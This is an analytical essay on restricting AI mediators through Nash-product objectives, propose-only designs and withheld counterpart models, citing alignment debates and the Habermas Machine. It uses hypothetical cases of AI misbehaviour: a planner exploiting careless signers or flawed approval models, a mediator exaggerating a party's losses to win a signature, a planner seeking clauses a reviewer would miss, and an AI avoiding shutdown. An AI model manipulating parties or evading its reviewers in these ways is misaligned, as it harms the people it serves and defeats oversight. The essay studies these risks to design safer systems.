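# Restricting AI Mediators to Cooperative Objectives, Proposals and Limited Information

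## What an AI mediator computes, and when its search becomes adversarial

An AI mediator is a system that helps two or more parties reach an agreement without being a party itself. It might suggest how two firms should divide the profits of a joint project, or draft a statement that a divided group could sign. To do this, it has to search through possible deals and predict how each party will respond. An opponent needs much the same abilities, so a system that can predict which fair offer both sides will accept can often also predict which bad offer one side will accept by mistake.

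Three restrictions might keep a mediator from using its abilities that way. Its designers can give it a cooperative objective, a score that rises with the gains of all the parties. They can make it propose-only, so that it suggests deals or wording and the parties stay free to refuse. Or they can withhold models of the parties, so that it knows less about how to influence any one of them. Looking at the mediator's components separately helps show what each restriction does.

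### The parts of a planner

A planner is a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions, scores them, and picks the action that scores best. A chess program predicts the positions that would arise after each legal move and the opponent's replies, and scores them by the estimated chance of winning. A mediator predicts whether each party would accept a possible deal and what that party would then get, and scores the outcome by some measure of how good it is. A planner's counterpart model is whatever it uses to predict a party's preferences, beliefs or responses.

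Papers on AI agents make similar distinctions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) rates a system's agency by its ability to act towards a goal, model outcomes, and change its behaviour when its model of the effects of actions changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that, to tamper with the source of its reward, a reward-maximizing system would need enough intelligence to plan the actions and foresee their long-term consequences, and enough "affordances", or means of acting, to carry out the plan. If that is right, a system with a bad objective does little harm as long as it lacks the foresight or the means, which is the hope behind restricting only one part of a planner.

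Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, built a negotiating planner for Diplomacy, a game in which seven players make and break alliances. Their agents are players, but a mediator would need the same computation. An agent looks for a deal by considering contracts that fix what it and another player will do next turn. A turn allows at least 10^21 legal actions, so the agent relies on samples. It simulates the turn many times, drawing the other players' moves from a neural network trained first on human games and then through trial and error. A second network estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. The agent then scores each contract by how much it raises both players' chances compared with having no contract. Agents that negotiated this way won up to 2.49 times as often as agents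 that chose their moves in the same way but could not communicate.

Some systems don't keep their predictions in a separate component like this. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explicit predictions about others, which a search uses, from implicit ones, which are part of a strategy that learning or evolution has adapted to the strategies of others. A system can therefore act as if it had a model of its counterpart even when no engineer could identify one.

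### Splitting 10 when the fallbacks are 2 and 0

Suppose parties A and B can run a project together that yields 10, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fail to agree, A still gets 2 from elsewhere and B gets nothing. The literature calls these fallbacks the disagreement point or the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Let x and y be the shares of A and B in a deal, and a and b their fallbacks. Neither party has a reason to accept less than its fallback, which leaves every split (x, y) from (2, 8) to (10, 0). The mediator needs a score to choose among these splits.

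Total welfare, x + y, doesn't help choose between splits here, because every split adds up to 10. The usual alternative is the Nash product, (x − a)(y − b), which multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks. The feasible deal with the largest Nash product is the Nash bargaining solution.

For A and B the product is (x − 2)(y − 0). Leaving part of the 10 undivided helps nobody, so y = 10 − x, and the product becomes (x − 2)(10 − x). This is zero at x = 2, where A gains nothing, and at x = 10, where B gains nothing. The curve between those points is symmetrical, so it peaks halfway, at x = 6, where the product is 4 × 4 = 16. An even split or a (7, 3) split would give 15. The Nash deal is therefore (6, 4), which gives each party its fallback plus half of the 8 that agreement adds. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, by the game theorist Narahari (2012), gives the general formula for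 gains that the parties can divide freely. A party's share is the total, plus its own fallback, minus the other's fallback, all divided by two, which again gives 6 and 4. The formula treats the fallbacks as fixed, though in practice they may depend on what each side threatens to do if talks fail.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives the rule of multiplying the parties' gains from four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other feasible deal should be better for both parties. Parties in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should leave the deal unchanged. The scale used to express each party's utility should not matter. Nash proved that only the deal with the largest product meets all four. In the running example, the possible gains, measured from each party's fallback, are any two amounts that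 add up to 8. This makes the parties' positions interchangeable, so each should gain 4, which is also the split with the largest product.

Total welfare and the Nash product can favor different deals when the size of the total depends on the deal. Nash gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money, and he assigns each object a utility for each person. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17 and a product of 60. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains become 14 and 4. The total rises to 18, the highest possible, but the product falls to 56. If Bill instead gives only the book and takes the pen, toy, knife and hat, the total is also 18, but Jack ends up 2 worse off than if they hadn't traded. A mediator that maximizes total welfare ranks these last two swaps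 equally, so it needs a separate rule against deals that leave one side worse off. It also needs a common unit for comparing Bill's utility with Jack's. The Nash product doesn't need a common unit, because doubling all of one person's utilities doubles the product for every deal and so doesn't change how the deals rank.

### When the search turns against someone

Now let the planner work for A alone, with x as its score. It can send B one of two draft contracts. Draft 1 contains a fee clause that B could easily miss, and Draft 2 is plain. B can sign without reading closely, or read the draft and object.

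| | B signs unread | B reads and pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 (hidden fee) | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| Draft 2 (plain terms) | A gets 6, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Whatever A gains in this game, B loses. B's best response to either draft, meaning the action that serves B best given what A has done, is to push back. If the planner predicts that B will do so, Draft 1 is worth 3 to A and Draft 2 is worth 5, so the planner sends Draft 2. If its counterpart model predicts that B will sign unread, Draft 1 is worth 8 and Draft 2 is worth 6, so the planner sends Draft 1. This exploits B's carelessness and leaves B with 2 instead of the 7 B would have got by reading carefully. It is an example of adversarial search, which means searching for actions that leave another party worse off or exploit its mistakes, given its predicted responses.

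A planner's search can also become adversarial when nobody's interests are opposed, if it exploits errors in a model of what a party approves of. A mediator seldom observes the parties' gains directly, so it may rely on an approval model, which learns to predict how much a person will like or endorse a proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how current systems use this technique. A neural network learns to predict how a human would rate a candidate behaviour, and training then searches for behaviour with high predicted ratings. Suppose B would rate three wordings of a deal 7, 6 and 3 out of 10. The approval model predicts 7, 6 and 9, because the third wording is flattering and flattery usually came with a good offer in the training data. The planner picks the third wording, which B would like least, because it has the highest predicted rating. This can happen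 even though the planner's score doesn't reward harming B, since the highest predictions are more likely than others to be overestimates.

The same work treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and argues that more capable systems make the problem worse. Still, it seems that an approval model does not have to be perfect, because an error only matters if the search reaches it. A planner that compares three drafts from human negotiators will reach fewer errors than one that generates a million of its own, though we would still need to know how the three drafts were produced.

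The two targets need different remedies. A planner stops working against B's interests if its score counts B's gains properly. A mediator that adds or multiplies the predicted approval of A and B already has a cooperative objective, but it can still go wrong if either prediction is wrong. The targets can also coincide. For example, a hidden fee may earn high predicted approval from B because B will not notice it.

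### What each restriction changes

If the cooperative objective (x − 2)y replaces the score x in the contract game, the planner sends Draft 2 whatever B does. Draft 2 gives a product of 16, against 12 for the alternative, if B signs unread, and 15 against 7 if B pushes back. The available actions and the predictions stay the same.

The propose-only rule shrinks the action set. The mediator may not sign for B, move money, or commit A to a penalty if B refuses. It may still propose either draft to B, so the rule does not exclude Draft 1.

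Withholding counterpart models limits the information a planner can use to predict what the other party will do. An information barrier keeps what the mediator knows about one party from the other party, and a stricter version denies the planner any model of B. How much this achieves depends on what the planner knows about people in general. If B signs unread with probability p, Draft 1 brings A an average of 3 + 5p and Draft 2 an average of 5 + p, so a planner working for A prefers Draft 1 whenever p is above one half. Knowing that most people skim contracts may be enough for it to choose Draft 1, even without any facts about B in particular.

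### Having a skill, using it, and being easy to convert

The only test so far, which draft the planner sends, shows only whether it uses a skill. A planner uses the skill of outmanoeuvring people when it picks actions that outmanoeuvre them. It has the skill when it contains the predictions and search methods needed to find such actions, even if it never picks one. It is easily converted when a small change, such as a new score, an instruction or a little further training, would make it start picking them. For example, a mediator that predicts B would sign Draft 1 unread, but sends Draft 2 because the product is higher, has the skill without using it. Changing one line of its code, from (x − 2)y to x, would convert it. A planner can also have the skill without being easy to convert, since a large network might hold the relevant predictions in a form that nobody knows how to redirect. A system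 without the skill might learn it quickly because it already has most of what the skill requires.

Dafoe and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to train cooperative skill without also training skill in coercion and competition. Understanding other people is often essential for cooperating with them, but it also reveals their weaknesses, and the ability to make credible promises is close to the ability to make credible threats. They leave open whether some abilities favour cooperation, and suggest trusted mediators as a possible example. They also ask whether researchers could build tests for the "coercive disposition" of AI agents. Such tests would mainly measure whether a system uses its coercive skill, so a system could pass them and still have the skill.

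The contract game gives the other side some support, because Draft 2 has the highest Nash product whether or not B reads the contract. A mediator could therefore do its job there without learning how B treats small print, while a planner working for A needs to know that. In real negotiations, however, a mediator may have to learn a good deal about what the parties overlook, what they fear and what they would do if talks broke down, in order to know which deals they will accept and keep. The dispute is over whether a planner restricted in its score, its actions or its information still acquires the skill of outmanoeuvring people.

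## The case for a cooperative objective

A planner chooses whatever raises its score, so designers can try to pick a score that harming people does not raise. Total welfare only partly meets that test, because a planner that maximizes it has no reason to avoid a hidden fee that merely moves money from B to A. The Nash product meets it better, because shifting a little money from B to A raises the product only if B was gaining more than A. Otherwise, the planner gains nothing by exploiting B's carelessness, and pushing B towards its fallback drives the product towards zero. Supporters add that the parties can tell from Nash's conditions what to expect from such a mediator.

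### What Nash's conditions guarantee

A bargaining rule picks one deal from any set of feasible deals. Nash set four conditions for such a rule, each of which protects the parties in some way.

Pareto optimality requires that no other feasible deal be better for both parties, which keeps the mediator from wasting value they could have shared. If A and B have 10 to divide, the mediator can't propose (5, 4), because (5.5, 4.5) is also available. Symmetry prevents a party from doing better just because it hired the mediator or spoke first.

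Independence of units means that a party gains nothing by rating every issue a thousand times as important as the other side does. To move the deal in its favour on one issue, it has to rate its other issues lower in comparison.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves the outcome unchanged. This blocks a familiar tactic, in which a negotiator makes an extreme demand such as (10, 0) so that (8, 2) looks moderate.

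A short proof shows that only one rule meets all four conditions. We measure each deal by the parties' gains, so that failing to agree gives (0, 0), and choose units in which the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party exactly 1. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1), and the product of their expected gains would be above 1. We then enlarge the set to include every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. The enlarged set is symmetrical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality force the rule to pick (1, 1). By the last condition, removing the added deals can't change the choice, so the rule must also pick the deal with the largest product in the original set.

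### A search with no opponent in it

When the mediator knows the parties' preferences and the fallbacks are fixed, it has to find the deal with the largest Nash product among those that give both parties at least their fallbacks. It needs this restriction because two losses multiply to a positive number. A deal that left A 5 below its fallback and B 4 below its own would score 20, more than the 16 of the best split.

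A planner working for A alone instead chooses the draft d that maximizes A's share, x(d, r(d)), where r(d) is B's predicted reply. B's habits, moods and mistakes all affect this objective through r, which does not appear in the Nash product.

Suppose A and B must also decide who keeps the project's brand name, which is worth 1 to A and 4 to B. If A keeps it, the best division of the 10 gives each party a gain of 4.5, and the product of the gains is 20.25. If B keeps it, the product is (x − 2)(14 − x), which peaks at 36 when x = 8 and each party gains 6. The mediator therefore gives B the brand and A 8 of the 10. It finds this deal by comparing what each party values, and both gain more than they would if A kept the brand. A contract with hundreds of clauses could take far more computing, but as in packing a truck, no opponent would be trying to make the problem harder.

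Real mediators seldom have all this information. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, note that classical methods require the whole frontier of efficient deals, which real data sets don't contain. They add that generative models often learn people's poor bargaining habits and so produce inefficient deals. They instead guide a generative model towards deals that leave neither side worse off than its fallback and come close to the Nash solution.

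*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes an algorithm that learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal, not how strongly the party feels. If the preferences are smooth and convex, the algorithm always ends at a proposal that no small change would improve for everyone. This supports the case for a cooperative objective because it suggests that a mediator can find efficient deals without detailed information about any party.

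### Why not build the harmful search and then block it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, has a more general argument for getting the objective right first. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, states it as the design rule that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If the operators don't want the AI to use the Internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't use it even if it had access. They may then disconnect it anyway, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell, but their plan shouldn't depend on doing so.

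The worry is about plans in which "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything". The search may cover kinds of strategy that the operators never imagined, so they can't be confident that they have blocked every one. Even if they have, they are using computing power to run a program that searches for ways to defeat them.

Yudkowsky's rule is about an AI and its operators, but it also applies to a mediator and the parties. Suppose a company runs a planner that maximizes A's share, and hires a reviewer to reject any draft with a hidden fee. The planner then has a reason to look for clauses that cost B money but that the reviewer won't recognize as fees. A better reviewer makes such clauses harder to find but doesn't remove the reason to look for them. If the planner maximizes the Nash product instead, such clauses don't help it, and the reviewer only has to catch mistakes.

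Arbital also distinguishes three ways to keep an AI safe in a domain: directing it to compute the right action, limiting it so that it doesn't compute in that domain at all, and opposing it so that its harmful actions fail. The entry recommends directing and limiting over opposing. In these terms, a cooperative objective directs the planner, and withholding models of its counterparts limits it. A propose-only rule opposes the planner, at least if it would do harm with more power.

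According to the entry, nobody knows how to follow the principle in full, because searches that people want tend to contain searches they don't want. A sufficiently capable AI that looks for any way to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

The cooperative objective removes the planner's reason to make B worse off, but it leaves a reason to overcome B's refusal. Suppose B refuses the (6, 4) deal out of anger, though B would be better off accepting it. Refusal gives a Nash product of zero and acceptance gives 16, so the planner has a reason to look for wording or timing that gets B to sign. Supporters can reply that human mediators also talk people into good deals, but how reassuring that is depends on the means of persuasion the planner can use.

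### Developing cooperative skills first

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin make a related argument about which skills researchers should work on. In a March 2022 seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series, they pointed out, as Dafoe and colleagues do, that skills central to cooperation can also be used to deceive and coerce. They proposed that the Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, should favour skills that robustly improve social welfare over those that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and presented early work on how to define and measure it.

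The Cooperative AI Foundation has since adopted the idea. In its mission statement, it defines the capabilities it wants as those that raise social welfare "in a wide range of environments", and it wants these to advance relative to dual-use ones. Requiring a wide range of environments excludes skills that help only when everybody means well, which makes the standard demanding.

Methods for finding deals with a high Nash product look like good candidates. They help parties who want to agree, and someone who wants to cheat B gains little from knowing which deal is best for A and B together. Methods for learning what B wants are a harder case because they also reveal what B would make concessions to avoid.

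The Foundation's own course unit *Back-fire Risks* counts essentially every capability that gives influence over others as dual-use. Punishment, for example, can serve extortion but also upholds the norms on which cooperation depends. The unit concedes that it is not yet clear what differential development would look like in this field. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory essay, defends the field more modestly, arguing that the dangerous capabilities are being developed elsewhere anyway, so the field's job is to study them, promote their beneficial uses and suppress harmful ones. That gives researchers a reason to build cooperative mediators, but it doesn't show that the mediators would lack dangerous skills.

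### Mediator.ai

Mediator.ai, an online service that launched in April 2026, applies Nash's rule to disputes such as those between business partners or roommates. Ian Clarke, who founded the peer-to-peer network Freenet, made the service, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI*. In the launch post, *Show HN*, Clarke (username sanity) recalls hiring a human mediator for a prenuptial agreement and having no systematic way to arrive at the final text. Nash's solution was systematic, but it requires a utility function from each party, which is a formula that assigns a number to any set of terms. Even experts struggle to write one for a complicated negotiation.

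Clarke gets around this problem by using comparisons, because language models are poor at estimating how much a draft is worth to someone but good at predicting which of two drafts that person would prefer. A language model first interviews each party about its preferences. The system then estimates the utility of drafts from comparisons between them.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, can turn comparisons between drafts into numerical utilities. It assumes that the chance of preferring draft 1 to draft 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂)), where u₁ and u₂ are the drafts' utilities. A draft that wins 73% of comparisons against another is then 1 unit better, and one that wins 88% is 2 units better. If "no deal" is among the options, the model also gives each party's gain over its fallback. The two parties' scales don't have to match, because the cooperative objective doesn't depend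 on the units of utility.

The estimated preferences then guide a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of drafts over many rounds. In each round, it scores the drafts by the product of the parties' estimated gains, keeps the best, and makes new ones by altering them or combining their clauses. Suppose one draft gives the parties gains of 3 and 5, for a score of 15, and another gives 7 and 1, for a score of 7. A new draft with the payment terms of one and the delivery date of the other might give 5 and 4. Its score of 20 is higher than both, so the algorithm keeps it for the next round.

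This is close to the search that supporters have in mind, since the system keeps drafts that it estimates are good for both sides. However, it can overrate a draft and keep one that isn't. The launch post describes how such a mediator can work but reports no results from real disputes.

A commenter on the launch post objected that the rule doesn't account for power, so the Nash deal won't be fair in the ordinary sense if one side can veto something it barely cares about but the other badly needs. Another replied that the rule does account for unequal power, while everyday fairness leaves it out. Both are right in a sense. If A's fallback rose from 2 to 6, the Nash deal would go from (6, 4) to (8, 2). A mediator that maximizes the Nash product neither uses its own abilities to increase A's advantage nor reduces that advantage.

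### Mediators that change the game

Mediator.ai looks for a deal after a dispute has arisen. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* is a 2026 position paper by Madmon and Tennenholtz from the Technion in Israel. They argue that mediators should step in earlier, when people choose which AI agents will bargain for them. These choices are themselves a game, because how well an agent does depends on the agent it faces.

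In the paper's main example, two players each choose either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves efficiency but shifts bargaining power to Player 2. Without a mediator, both players choose the cheap model and Player 2 adds the tool.

| Choice of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool (no mediator) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
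| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, without the tool (mediator bans it) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Madmon and Tennenholtz count the ban as an improvement because it raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but Player 2 loses 0.05. A mediator that maximized the Nash product, with the unmediated outcome as the fallback, would reject the ban and aim for the strong models, the only combination in the example that leaves both players better off. If Player 1 could compensate Player 2, the ban would be better for both, since an even split of the extra 0.67 would give each player about 4.24. Designers can therefore define "cooperative" differently, and only some definitions protect each party from loss.

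The paper also considers mediators that don't restrict the parties' choices. Two parties must choose a free-form or structured format for their agents' messages. They get 5 and 3 if both choose free-form, 3 and 5 if both choose structured, and −2 each if they differ. A mediator can flip a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither party gains by ignoring the advice, and each gets 4 on average. Alternatively, the mediator can promise a bonus of 8 to whichever party chooses free-form while the other doesn't. Each party then does better with free-form whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

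These mediators predict how the parties will respond, because otherwise they couldn't determine that the advice or the bonus would work. The paper even lists controlling what the parties learn as a possible form of mediation. The best case for such designs must therefore be that a good objective leads them to use their model of the parties well, not that they have no such model.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a mediator that acts for the players. They gave six language models four social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Without any added mechanism, the models defected throughout.

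Under mediation, a player can delegate its decision to a third party, the mediator, which chooses according to who else has delegated. The players know the mediator's full plan in advance. The plan might be, for example, to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating too yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the other player defects, both choices yield 1, so a selfish player never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

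Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with repeated play, reputation systems, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do. Contracts and mediation worked best for getting capable models to cooperate. Cooperation also became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which strategies with higher payoffs spread, so it doesn't seem to depend on the models being kind. The result supports the view that selfish agents will use a mediator that serves them all. It is weaker evidence about planners, because a mediator with a fixed, public plan doesn't search for anything during the game. The mediator's plan also relies on a penalty, since it defects against any player who doesn't use it.

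### What the case assumes

The optimization has no opponent only if participants give the mediator honest inputs. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a mediator that helps groups write a shared document by proposing compromise texts. The paper openly assumes that the mediator knows every participant's ideal text, perhaps because participants have disclosed it. But a participant who expects the mediator to split the difference may prefer to disclose a more extreme text. In the running example, B could claim a fallback of 4 instead of 0 and receive 6 instead of 4.

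The fallbacks must also stay fixed. In the split of 10, every unit that A adds to its own fallback or removes from B's moves half a unit of the deal to A. If A can do either by making threats, the parties will compete over threats before the cooperative search begins.

Finally, the score has to be the one the designers intended, and it has to stay that way. Getting it right at the start is harder than it sounds. Briman and colleagues' mediator merges two groups around the text with the smallest sum of distances to the groups' own texts, weighting each distance by the group's relative size. They state that in ordinary space this gives the weighted average of the two positions, which would be true if the distances were squared. Their formula uses plain distances, so the minimum lies at the larger group's own text. If groups of 30 and 10 people start 8 units apart, adopting the larger group's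 text gives a sum of 2, while the weighted average gives 3. A mediator that followed the formula exactly would offer the smaller group no compromise. Even a correct score protects the parties only until someone replaces it, and whoever runs the mediator may be able to do that without telling them.

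## The case for letting the AI only propose

A veto can protect the parties even when the mediator is maximizing the wrong objective. Suppose the operator has secretly replaced the Nash product with A's share. If the mediator can only propose deals, and nothing happens until both parties accept, B can still reject an offer that would leave it worse off than no deal. Supporters of propose-only mediators therefore need to show only that the parties can recognize a bad offer, not that the mediator has a good objective.

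### The range of deals both parties accept

In the split of 10, the parties have fallbacks of 2 and 0. If they judge offers correctly, they will accept only deals from (2, 8) to (10, 0), so neither can end up below its fallback, whatever the mediator proposes.

This argument doesn't depend on how the mediator chooses its proposals, so the bound also holds for a mediator far more capable than the parties. It also holds if a party gives the mediator false information. If B claims a fallback of 8, a mediator that believes B will propose (2, 8), which gives A the same as its fallback of 2. If B claims 9, no deal appears to satisfy both parties, and A still gets its fallback.

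The bound requires each party to know what an offer is worth and what it would get without a deal. The mediator must also be unable to penalize refusal, for instance by fining a party that says no or damaging its fallback. If a party misjudges an offer or its fallback, it can lose at most the size of its error. If B overestimates offers by at most 1, the worst deal it will accept leaves it 1 below its fallback. But a capable mediator may be better at finding such errors, or at causing them through its choice of wording and timing.

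The bound doesn't determine how the parties divide the surplus of 8. A mediator that favours A can propose (9, 1), and B will accept if it only compares 1 with 0. The contract with the hidden fee also passes, because B gets 2 by signing it unread, which is still above B's fallback.

The bound compares a deal with having no deal, which may be the wrong comparison. If A and B would have agreed on (6, 4) without a mediator, accepting (9, 1) leaves B 3 worse off. A veto protects B better when refusing one offer doesn't end the talks. Suppose that after a refusal the parties have an even chance of agreeing on (6, 4) and otherwise get their fallbacks. Refusing is then worth 4 to A and 2 to B on average, so the acceptable deals shrink to those between (4, 6) and (8, 2). If the parties were certain to reach (6, 4) on their own, they would accept nothing else. How well a veto protects them therefore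 depends heavily on whether they can dismiss the mediator and keep talking.

### Tool AI, AI services and Scientist AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea of keeping an AI safe by having it only advise. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The relevant part is available as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users who dislike that route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick them into taking it.

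Karnofsky describes a "tool" and an "agent" as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Programmers can choose the tool version as long as they can separate the two steps. Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture of how very general AI would work. If more data would help, the tool can report what it would collect and why, and people can decide whether to let it.

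A tool in this sense has to show A and B how the best few splits scored and how it estimated their gains, which is a stricter standard than only proposing. A mediator that shows them one draft, worded to get their signatures, is also only proposing, but it isn't reporting its calculation.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a range of systems that perform particular tasks and could together do whatever a general intelligence can. Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" rather than a necessary engine of progress (quoted in the wiki entry *Comprehensive AI Services*). *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (Baumann, 2020) adds that, in Drexler's view, humans might keep control of high-level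 strategic decisions. A mediator built this way might use one service to draft deals, another to estimate their value and a third to look for hidden drawbacks, while the parties make the decisions.

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. The paper suggests using it for research and as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's planned action would cause harm. In a negotiation, it could estimate for B how likely a contract is to leave B below its fallback, without needing to recommend a contract or have a goal of getting B to sign one.

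Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio would each limit AI in a different way. Karnofsky's tool can plan but doesn't execute its plans, Drexler's services divide the work into bounded tasks, and Bengio's system has no goal to pursue in the world. A propose-only rule imposes only Karnofsky's limit, and only if making a proposal doesn't count as executing a plan.

### Advice as an action

Yudkowsky disputes that last condition in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, picks the one with the highest utility, and reports it. Yudkowsky objects that the reporting step involves a hard problem. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but its reason is a search tree with billions of positions. A planner that recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer may have reasons that no human can check.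 To be useful, such a system has to choose among possible explanations, which Yudkowsky calls "explanation-actions", by predicting what each would lead the user to believe.

The designers then need a score for explanations, and the obvious ones reward bad explanations. Yudkowsky cites an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the person will soon die and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The person then dies by suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was accurate. If the score instead rewards good outcomes, the system may tell people falsehoods that lead them to do what the score counts as good. If it rewards the user's happiness, the system can raise its score by talking the user into taking drugs.

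A mediator that maximizes the Nash product also has a reason to overcome a refusal. Suppose it predicts that the parties will accept (6, 4) with probability 0.5 if it describes the deal plainly, and 0.9 if it exaggerates what B would lose by refusing. Exaggerating raises the expected product from 8 to 14.4. Karnofsky's tool would avoid this because it scores only the deals and then reports them in a fixed format.

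The dispute seems to be about whether a fixed format is enough. It probably is when two parties are dividing one sum, because they can check the numbers themselves. But if a contract has hundreds of clauses, somebody has to decide what to put in the summary. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit the downside that matters most to people, or frame the suggestion as attractively as possible. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it more.

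Gwern also uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue against the proposal. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic, and advice that suits each driver can make an area's roads worse for everyone. Drivers can veto any route, but this doesn't prevent the problem because each driver has a good reason to follow the advice.

Yudkowsky concedes that routing plans through people may have some value. In his reply, he describes earlier attempts to work out what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion", but admits to little progress in stating it precisely. The veto bound is one precise answer for a simple case, in which people know what each offer is worth. The problem is harder when they depend on the AI to tell them.

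### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a propose-only mediator is safe, its users may later let it carry out its proposals. Karnofsky's two programs differ only in their last step, so replacing "summarize" with "execute" turns a tool into an agent. Gwern argues that people will have strong reasons to make that change.

Requiring a human check slows the AI down. If the check takes half the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace, and a competitor who removes the check has a large advantage. Human checks can also lose their value. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the human players at first chose most of the moves, and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

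Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives data. An agent can also limit itself to reporting, as a tool does, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

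Karnofsky anticipated that people racing for power might well build agents, but he argued that they would be ignoring obvious safety advice, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. Yudkowsky replied that software had never normally been limited to giving advice. A car's stability control makes adjustments without the driver approving each one, and a trading program places orders without someone confirming each one.

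Parties to a dispute should keep a veto even if an AI mediator is more skilled than they are, because the deal will bind them and the mediator's skill doesn't give it the right to agree on their behalf. A human chess partner, by contrast, is there only to improve the moves and becomes useless once the computer plays better alone. This difference should slow the shift towards letting AI accept deals in a divorce or a peace negotiation, but it may do little to slow it for a firm that signs thousands of small supply contracts a month and would happily let software accept them.

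### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator that only proposes is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never spoke to each other directly, and each question took about 15 minutes.

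Each member first writes a private opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model reads the opinions and writes candidate statements for the group. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the candidates. In this report's terms, the reward model is both a counterpart model and an approval model.

The system then simulates an election using the predicted rankings. Suppose it predicts that three of the five members prefer statement S to statement T, and that four prefer S to U. S beats each rival head to head, so it wins. The voting rule also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system uses rankings because adding up predicted approval would let people gain influence by exaggerating how much they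 like or dislike an option.

The members themselves then rank the statements, and the same rule picks a winner. Each member writes a private critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to generate revised statements and runs another simulated election. The members vote on the revised statements, then choose between the initial and revised winners.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one participant acted as mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but had some training and could earn a generous bonus when the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Members also preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the initial one in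 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the sample. In a separate experiment, they ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their critiques than when it hadn't.

According to the 2026 follow-up, the simulated election did more than any other component to produce statements that people endorsed. The proposals were good largely because the machine predicted how each person would react. This complicates the case for propose-only systems, because a mediator with a worse objective could use the same predictions.

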